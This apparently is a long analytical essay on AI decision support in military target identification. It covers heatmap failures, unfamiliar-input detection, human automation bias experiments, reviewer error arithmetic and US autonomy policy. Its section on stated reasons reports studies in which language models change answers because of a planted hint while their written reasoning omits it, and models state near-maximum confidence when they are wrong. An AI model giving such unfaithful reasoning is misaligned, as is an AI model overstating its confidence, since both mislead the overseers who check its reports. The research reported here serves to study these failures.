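This has happened with radar. Researchers have trained networks for decades on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and now reach about 99% accuracy. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to one such network in 2018 and found that for six of the ten vehicles it relied on the ground around them. Shaya, who recounts that result in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), blanked out the middle of every picture and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.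 On a newer set with 40 civilian vehicle types, it was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Those networks were trained only on backgrounds, so the figures show that the background reveals the answer, but they don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on it. Tests on unfamiliar scenes give better evidence of that reliance. On scenes absent from training, a network that used whole pictures got 22.8% right, while one that used only the vehicle got 30.8%, so learning from the background had made the first network less accurate there.

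Heatmaps can reveal such a shortcut to someone who knows where to look. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which the developers deliberately gave a model a marker to rely on. The model scored 98% on marked pictures and 63% on clean ones. The warmest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in every marked picture, and on the same spot in 92% of the clean ones. The textbook describes this as a success for Grad-CAM, because the model still depended on that spot when the marker was absent. An officer who had only one clean picture, with a warm patch over empty sea, would have had little chance of working out why the patch was there.

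### Tests in which heatmaps mislead

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) put the user in that officer's position. They trained models on shortcuts, then checked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut the user did not already suspect. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to shortcuts in models that had not learned any.

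In an older, harsher test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's learned values with random ones. The premise was that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learning is gone. A second check used networks trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Most of the others produced plausible-looking maps for networks whose predictions were no better than chance.

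The submarine officer compared two maps, so it matters whether maps for different labels differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, drew maps for a model's first and second choices on the same picture and measured how much the most important 5% of points overlapped. For Grad-CAM, they found no evidence that the typical overlap was below half on three of four networks. On the fourth it was lower, but not when they drew the map from a different layer. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, cites a case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly the same on one picture of a dog. Williamson and colleagues did not test RISE, and the white paper's two maps do highlight different parts of the boat, but they cover only one picture, which the team chose.

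Eye-catching objects, such as a harpoon against the sky, cause a further problem. In *Feature salience* (2026), watermarks and differences in brightness often received two to three times the average importance in every setting tested, whether or not they helped with the task.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the map or the model is at fault. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with the actual defects on silicon wafers. For two networks, the Grad-CAM maps barely correlated with the defects (0.037 and 0.015). Either the maps were wrong, or the networks were classifying wafers by something other than the defects. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found with breast scans that the ranking of methods depends on the test. A map that looks plausible to a doctor may still misrepresent the model.

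A heatmap is therefore best used to suggest where to look and what to try. If the officer covers the harpoon and the "patrol boat" score drops from 20% to 8%, the harpoon probably mattered. Even this is not conclusive, because covering part of a picture also makes it unlike anything in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that such methods help with triage and debugging but cannot by themselves explain a network's internal computation.

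### Confidently wrong about something new

The submarine's software raised a warning because no class scored high, but an unfamiliar vessel can easily get a high score. The standard formula that converts a network's raw totals into scores has no "none of these" option. Suppose a strange vessel gets a total of 4 for "patrol boat", 1 for "training ship" and −1 for each of the other 18 classes. The formula gives "patrol boat" 85%. If every total were 10 lower, so that the vessel hardly resembled any class, the score would still be 85%, because the formula uses only the differences between totals.

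*Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes the same weakness in self-driving cars, whose detectors may miss objects outside their fixed list of categories or give them a familiar label with too much confidence.

An incomplete set of reference pictures can make this worse. Shaya trained networks on radar pictures of 40 vehicle types from one angle above the horizon, but included only 30 of those types from a second angle, 45 degrees away. When shown one of the ten missing types from the second angle, the networks named it correctly 9% of the time and mistook it for one of the 30 types 89.5% of the time. Networks trained without any pictures from the second angle did better, naming the same ten types correctly 22.4% of the time. Apparently the first networks had learned to associate the second angle with the 30 types.

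The network was 68.6% accurate on the 30 types from that angle, so a user would have had little reason to distrust it. The experiment recorded the labels the network chose but not its scores, so it can't confirm Shaya's description of the wrong answers as confident. The ten types were also not entirely new to the network.

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch such cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes how software gives each input an uncertainty score and developers check how well that score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The simplest detectors use the white paper's method and flag any picture whose highest class score is low. Others flag pictures whose internal representations in the network are far from those of the training pictures.

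These detectors also need a threshold, and their usefulness depends on base rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vessels are of an unknown type, and the detector flags nine of them along with 5% of the rest. The officer gets about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are for vessels of known types, and may stop reading the warnings.

A classifier can also be right about unfamiliar pictures. In tests on radar pictures of vehicles, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found one set in which the detector flagged most of the pictures as unfamiliar, although the classifier still got them right. In another set, the detector flagged fewer pictures and the classifier was less accurate. The paper concludes that its detector was a poor guide to when the classifier fails.

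Shaya proposes a cruder method that may work better for radar. The operator always knows the angle of the picture, so software can find the reference picture of each candidate vehicle taken from the closest angle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap between the angles is large. In the experiments with a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. The method requires no insight into the network, but somebody must have recorded what is in the library, and it would not help with a vehicle missing from the library.

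### Reasons and confidence in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a coloured map. In a white paper, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine a chat assistant that reports an enemy armoured vehicle beside a school and tells the operator that it is not a valid target under the rules of engagement. They warn that such an assistant may give bad advice if the outside information it looks up is out of date. Its fluent explanation could also make an error like the one at Minab harder to notice. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar assistant for radar analysts.

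A model's stated reasons are faithful if they reflect what produced its answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option and its written reasoning never mentions the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

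The failure rate, like an error rate, depends on the denominator. If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and leaves out the hint in 120 of those cases, its reasoning fails the test in 60% of the switches but only 12% of all questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model may also mention a hint in a final check when it had no influence, so finding the hint in the text doesn't show that it affected the answer. These are fair objections to the tests as a measure of honesty, but they matter less to an analyst, who mainly wants to know whether the explanation omits something that changed the answer.

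The evidence does not support one general figure for how often models pass. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work showing that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning. One study it covers found that three early reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Other work suggests that the working may be more faithful than the explanation the user sees. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how ideas emerge across the network's layers as the model writes, and train a classifier on those traces, rather than on the text, to spot unfaithful reasoning.

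Analysts can run a version of the hint test themselves. For example, an assistant might receive a picture of the Minab school with the old label, "Guard facility", and write that the layout looks military. If its answer changes when the analyst removes the label, the label drove the first answer, whatever reasons the assistant gave.

A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, with 3 to 9 billion learned values, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models need separate evidence, and in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several were reasonably accurate but still did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

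A model that is often right can still score worse than guesswork if it is overconfident. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence averages 0.27, while someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% averages 0.19.

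*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to models having learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. That is probably too simple, because *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a usable estimate of accuracy inside the models it studied and reduced calibration error by steering the stated figure towards it. Developers may therefore be able to get better figures, but an analyst who just types "how sure are you?" should not treat the reply as a probability.

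### Explanations or proven performance

Scholars disagree about whether the users of a military system need explanations. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that the law of war depends on foresight. Commanders must predict an attack's effects, and they can't take precautions against failures nobody can anticipate. If something goes wrong, the army must find the cause and prevent a repetition, and a court must establish what the person responsible could have foreseen. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that giving up all interpretability for performance would violate the law. They write mainly about robotic weapons and set aside software that only supports decisions, so their argument applies to identification scores by analogy.

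They think commanders need a reasonable understanding of how a model will behave in the situation at hand, but don't expect them to examine its inner workings in the field. Most interpretation should happen during development, when engineers can find weaknesses and pass them on to users as conditions of use. They cite as a warning the Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

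The same two scholars' later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), gives priority to performance once a system meets the legal minimums for both performance and explainability. The Asser Institute's *New publication* (2024) explains that the two trade off because models simple enough to understand often predict less well, and the extra errors can kill people.

Wood gives explanations a smaller role. Soldiers need to know when a system works and when it doesn't, and they can learn this without an account of its internal reasoning. Wood would rather have people train with a particular system until they can predict its behaviour. Explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair the system. In combat, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and soldiers may not read a long one. Commanders may also assume that anybody can operate a system because it provides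 explanations. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* takes nearly the opposite position, that officers who cannot inspect a recommendation's premises are not verifying anything when they approve it.

Wood's argument is convincing for a missile that homes in on radar signals, because its users can learn which signals trigger it. It is weaker for a model that scores people, because users learn to predict a system's failures by seeing them, and an army that does not check whom it killed sees few of them. Good test results also describe the model's performance across a group, so an analyst cannot use them to tell whether Christo's six calls went to a brother.

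The analyst needs the call records to find that out, not an account of how the network weighed them. The distinction between a model's evidence and its workings seems to be the most useful one in the dispute. Analysts can often manage without understanding how a model works if others have tested it well, but they cannot verify a nomination without the evidence behind it.

Putting performance first also needs a qualification, because the result depends on both the model and its reviewer. Suppose an opaque model nominates 100 people, five of them civilians, and the reviewer has too little information to remove any. A more readable model nominates 100 people, eight of them civilians, but the reviewer can see why each person was nominated and removes half of the civilians, leaving four. If the reviewer removed only a quarter of them, six would remain and the opaque model would be better. Klaudia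 Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, researchers at the Asser Institute, make the general point in Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* that a system that performs well can still have unintended consequences because of how people interact with it.

### The minimum an analyst needs

Legal rules are too abstract for a developer to work out from them what to put on the screen. Kwik (2026) raises this problem in the slides *Risks to IHL Compliance*, which also list performance metrics, training, data and the interface as context-dependent. The failures of heatmaps, stated reasons and stated confidence suggest that an analyst should be able to see four things before accepting any score.

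| What the analyst needs | The boat | Christo |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying data and its age | The original picture, with the time and distance | The dated call records, camera footage and original text messages |
| What raised the score | The object at the bow | Online contacts, six calls, three sightings near a base |
| What would lower it | Covering the bow; finding nets on deck | Learning that a relative in the army explains the contacts |
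| Conditions of the tests | The 20 ship classes, and the range and weather | The town and date, and the error rate among people who scored 7 |

As at Minab, what matters is the age of the observation, not of the database entry.

Software can remove one feature at a time to find what raised a score, but the results are misleading when several features have the same cause. If Christo's followers, Facebook connections and calls all come from having a brother in the army, removing any one of them may hardly change his score, because the other two remain. Each then looks unimportant, although together they account for most of the score. The analyst should be able to remove them as a group.

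An analyst who knows what would lower the score knows what to look for next. With a threshold of 7, Christo's nomination depends on every point, so if discounting the contacts brings him down to 4, finding out about the brother is more useful than another week of phone records. If nothing the analyst could plausibly discover would change the score, the software cannot help test the nomination, and the analyst has to look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

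The developer should describe the test conditions in enough detail for an analyst to compare them with the case on the screen. A score of "99% accurate" does not help the submarine officer if the test included no fishing boats. If the developer cannot say whether the test included them, the officer should treat the boat as one the model has never seen.

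## Experiments on people who receive identification advice

An analyst who has the call records and the test conditions may not use them, because the software has already given an answer. One possible error is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues illustrate aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

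### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The screen described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. Each person judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds with feedback.

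The main results concern AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. According to the paper, the cadets were less prone than the civilians to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

Kahn and colleagues calculated these figures as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with German market listings, uses the clearer measure, reporting harmful agreement as a share of only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

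The 45% figure is a bigger problem. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials is roughly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right cannot have needed correcting that often. The paper counts people as following advice only when they change their answer, so it seems to have recorded many people as rejecting the AI's advice when they already agreed with it.

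A rough correction is possible if participants' first answers on the easier pictures were as accurate as their practice answers.

| Estimate for the easier pictures | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 77% | 52% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it | about 10% | about 35% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI contradicted it | about 50% | about 80% |

The cadets' figure in the last row is very uncertain. It would be 25% if 85% of their first answers were right, and 63% if 70% were. The cadets are still better at resisting wrong advice after the correction, but the supposed tie on aversion may disappear, since they could have been better at accepting correct advice too. People in both groups seem to have kept wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

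Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason to doubt it, because cadets still did better after they controlled for knowledge of AI, trust in AI and practice scores, and none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. The gap may be due to something else about West Point, or to changes in the three years between the two surveys, when AI tools became much more familiar.

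Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as in training (4.6%). These rates combine AI and human advisers, which the cadets treated much the same. The description made little difference to the civilians. The paper treats the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in this experiment advisers were right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to accuracy. Analysts who hear that a system is "90% accurate" are in the same position if it was tested in another town or at a higher threshold.

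These results may not apply to working analysts reading a file on a person, because the participants were officer cadets judging still pictures. The cadets also saw a sentence about the adviser where a targeting system would show a score. Every wrong answer from the AI came as explicit advice, so the design could not test the kind of automation bias in which people miss something because no warning appears, as reportedly happened with Maven before the Minab strike.

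### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians were a subset of the larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), so the two studies are not independent. The larger survey gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits.

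Half of the advice was right, however, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. A fall to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Some evidence in the study supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more AI background. Few people were at the top of the range for AI background, though, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

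People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They presented the task as a drone operation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and it contradicted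 them at random in half of the trials.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Some participants saw a humanoid robot with gestures and facial expressions, and others saw a plain machine that answered in a text box. The type of machine made little difference. Even the plain one led online participants to reverse 65.1% of their identifications.

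Part of the gap between this and the aircraft study comes from their different denominators. The 9.0% for civilians covers all the easier trials, while the 58.3% and 67.3% cover only trials in which the robot disagreed. The closest comparable figure for civilians is the estimated 35% who gave up a right answer, which is still much lower than 58.3% or 67.3%.

The rest probably comes from what people could check. In the easier aircraft trials, participants could see the features that determined the answer. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, participants never learned whether their earlier answers were right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Online participants also rated the robot better at the task than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5).

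Someone who thinks the robot is more accurate has good reason to switch to its answer. If a person is correct 65% of the time and thinks the robot is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors, they should expect the robot to be right in 68% of their disagreements. The participants' reasoning may therefore have been sound, but they were wrong about the robot's accuracy and the experiment gave them no way to find out.

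*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar effect of uncertainty. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw a face recognition system's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they switched to it in 33% of the trials where their first answer had been a guess, 15% where they had called it probable and 7% where they had called it definite.

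An analyst who has 20 seconds to review a stranger's file, as some officers described in Gaza, is in a situation closer to the drone task than to the aircraft task. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their drone task did not imitate real military procedure, and their participants were students and online volunteers. The percentages may not apply to trained analysts, but people with little information have good reason to rely on whatever advice they get.

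### A number beside the verdict

Face-matching research has also directly tested whether people do better with a score than with only a verdict. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had Londoners compare 160 pairs of faces, one in ten of which showed two different people. Participants judged each pair first unaided and then with help from a real face recognition system. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. A second group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

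People who saw only the verdict and people who saw the scores improved by about the same amount. But the verdict group became more likely to say "match", and so more likely to mistake two different people for the same person. Their confidence also shifted as much for pairs near the threshold as for clear cases. The score group changed their minds less when a score was near the threshold, as they should.

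A display of "7, threshold 7" is therefore better than "nominated" for someone like Christo, whose score only just reached the threshold. The experiment could not test whether a score helps people catch the system's mistakes, because the system made none. No participant matched its perfect record, although the researchers had told everyone it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

Showing analysts a score can also mislead them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, though the difference was only a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is useful if the scores are calibrated, but in a town where half of the people scored 80% are civilians, it would make analysts more confident in wrong nominations.

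The layout of the results can also matter. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had 180 people look for a face in lists of 50 candidates, modelled on a system that Italian police use. When the list did not contain the right person, participants picked fewer wrong people from a screen showing several faces than from screens showing four faces or one.

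### Reasons beside the verdict

Explanations have improved accuracy less than their popularity suggests. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested participants in three stages. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation had not improved their accuracy. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by copying its answers.

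Explanations may not help experts either. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and found that explanations brought no improvement over plain advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, neither of two kinds of explanation changed how confident people were or how much they said they had relied on the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects in medicine.

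These results are not a reason to withhold the evidence behind a nomination from analysts. Analysts can use evidence such as a list of dated phone calls to reach a different answer from the AI's, which an explanation of the AI's answer does not let them do.

In the same medical review, 76 of 87 comparisons favoured people with AI over people without it. This is compatible with the disappointing face-matching results because people can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI alone. Hua and colleagues found that the system's help raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone scored 92.3%. Participants sometimes overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. An army that compared analysts with and without the software would see the improvement, but would not learn how many of the software's mistakes its analysts approved.

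*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 863 people in which AI advice lowered the rate of withheld judgements by 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes made no clear difference to this reduction. AI advice also lowered accuracy, by 17 percentage points in the ordinary condition and 11 when the stakes were higher. In targeting, "I don't know" has legal consequences, because the law of war treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons gives the analyst no way to record that doubt.

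### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. Half gave their judgement before seeing an AI's assessment, and the others saw the assessment first. The AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third.

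In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The order had the opposite effect in the two cases the AI got right, where 63.2% of those who saw the assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

Judging first lost most of its benefit once people saw the AI's wrong assessment. Among those who had judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. Few of them adopted the AI's assessment outright, and many switched to "medium probability". Judging first therefore helps mainly if the first judgement affects how the case is handled, for instance if a disagreement with the AI automatically sends it to someone else.

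Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Officials reportedly depart from its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, and the low-risk ones may usually be right. But if officials also rarely override the high-risk ratings, which are mostly wrong, they are probably not checking them closely.

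Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that preserves a person's first judgement by having the person and an AI assess each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. On more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person.

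The gain came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted their answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, and when wrong advice contradicted it, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These figures are consistent with the corrected estimates for the aircraft study. Outside the drone task, people seem to ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

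For targeting, though, the procedure has a serious weakness. When the AI was wrong, the final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than under the usual arrangement. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. The procedure still produced more right answers overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but this comparison gives equal weight to a missed fighter and a dead civilian. An army could keep the separate first judgement but treat any disagreement as a reason not to strike, which would miss more real targets and spare more civilians.

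### What a review removes

Suppose that software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 45 (5%) of the 900 right ones. The reviewer then approves 915 nominations, of which 60 (6.6%) are wrong. More than half of the 85 rejections are mistakes, which may frustrate commanders who want targets.

The value of an approval is easiest to see in odds:

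odds of a real target after approval = odds before × (share of right nominations approved ÷ share of wrong nominations approved)

This reviewer's approval multiplies the odds by about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60), raising them from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Each independent report in the Minab example multiplied the odds by nine, so the approval is much weaker evidence, even though it looks like a separate confirmation in the file.

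Time pressure can weaken it further. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for 10, 5 or 2 seconds. On pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 31%, 45% and 44%, relative to their first answers. With only two such pairs in each condition, the differences could be due to chance. If the percentages are accurate, a reviewer who would catch 58 of the 100 wrong nominations alone would catch about 40 after seeing the software's verdict with ten seconds to look, and about 32 with two seconds. The full effect of hurrying would be larger, because people's first answers also get worse when they have less time.

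The lower catch rates in the table are assumptions, and every reviewer still rejects 5% of the right nominations.

| Wrong nominations caught, out of 100 | Nominations approved | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| 32 | 923 | 68 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 935 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 945 | 90 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |

The last reviewer rejects right and wrong nominations at the same rate, so the approved list contains the same share of wrong nominations as the original. An outsider might still take the 50 recorded rejections as proof that the review was working. A rejection rate means little unless someone also checks how many of the rejected nominations were wrong. No army seems to have published what share of wrong nominations its reviewers catch. An army could measure this by adding files on known civilians to the review queue.

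Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when the software improves. In earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half when only one pair in ten was. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, about 125 would get past the reviewer. If better software cut the wrong nominations to 100, nearly 50 would still get past. An 80% reduction in the software's errors would therefore reduce the errors that reviewers miss by only about 60%.

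Adding a second reviewer helps if they judge independently. A second reviewer as skilled as the first would reduce the 60 wrong approvals to 36 and leave 812 correct ones, so 4.2% of the final list would be wrong. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the file is unlikely to do as well. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of faces. A label showing an earlier decision influenced the volunteers' judgement just as much when it came from a person as when it came from a computer. To get the full benefit of the second review, the army would have to hide both the software's verdict and the first reviewer's decision until the second reviewer had given an answer.

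## Rules and proposals on where a person must decide

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but not to use a second reviewer or to hide the software's result from the first. Armies and governments therefore decide these things themselves. Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI to make them.

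Officials often respond to questions about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", but that phrase doesn't specify what the human decides. Christo's case involved five decisions. Somebody made membership of the enemy army the target class, and somebody set the threshold at 7. An analyst built the case against him, a commander approved the strike, and someone could have stopped it before the weapon hit. The first two decisions affect everyone the model scores, and the people who make them usually have days to think. The other three concern one man and may take only minutes. An army can have an officer approve every strike even though nobody has looked at the threshold for a year.

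### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using them. The directive doesn't specify a level or require a person to approve each target. Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves can enter service if three senior officials approve them before development and three approve them again before fielding. A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe the department's practice but is more than the text requires.

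Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. These exemptions cover only materiel targets, such as missiles, so an autonomous weapon designed to kill people would need the senior review.

Parts of the directive would be valuable for any model that produces identification scores. Developers must test against enemies who adapt, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Officials must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. A substantial change in the algorithm, the intended targets or the place of use requires a new senior review. Under such a rule, an army that moved a model from the first invented town to the second would have to retest it there, and would have a chance to learn that 27 of the 60 nominees were civilians.

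However, the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". A recognition model inside an armed drone is part of a weapon system. If the same model runs at a headquarters and sends its nominations to a drone crew, the most natural reading is that the directive does not cover it, although its mistakes could kill the same people. The department's 2020 AI principles seem to cover such software. They require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but do not require senior review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

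The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to revise the directive, but it is unclear whether a new version exists. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revision would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations as well as by weapons. He also asked which civilian-protection staff were responsible for the risks of such systems.

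The memorandum orders a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could cover nomination software more directly than a directive about weapons. It also orders standard test methods and a staff curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. But its main aim is faster adoption, and it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can disable or block the use of an AI system that the forces depend on. This makes it harder for companies to enforce their own limits, such as Anthropic's insistence that humans make the final decision to use force.

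### When the software starts the attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it, and the latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Outsiders have only the passages quoted in a Bloomberg story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that in current practice "a human initiates actions", and it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

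These lines come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe how the Pentagon expects targeting to develop and don't by themselves authorise anything. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

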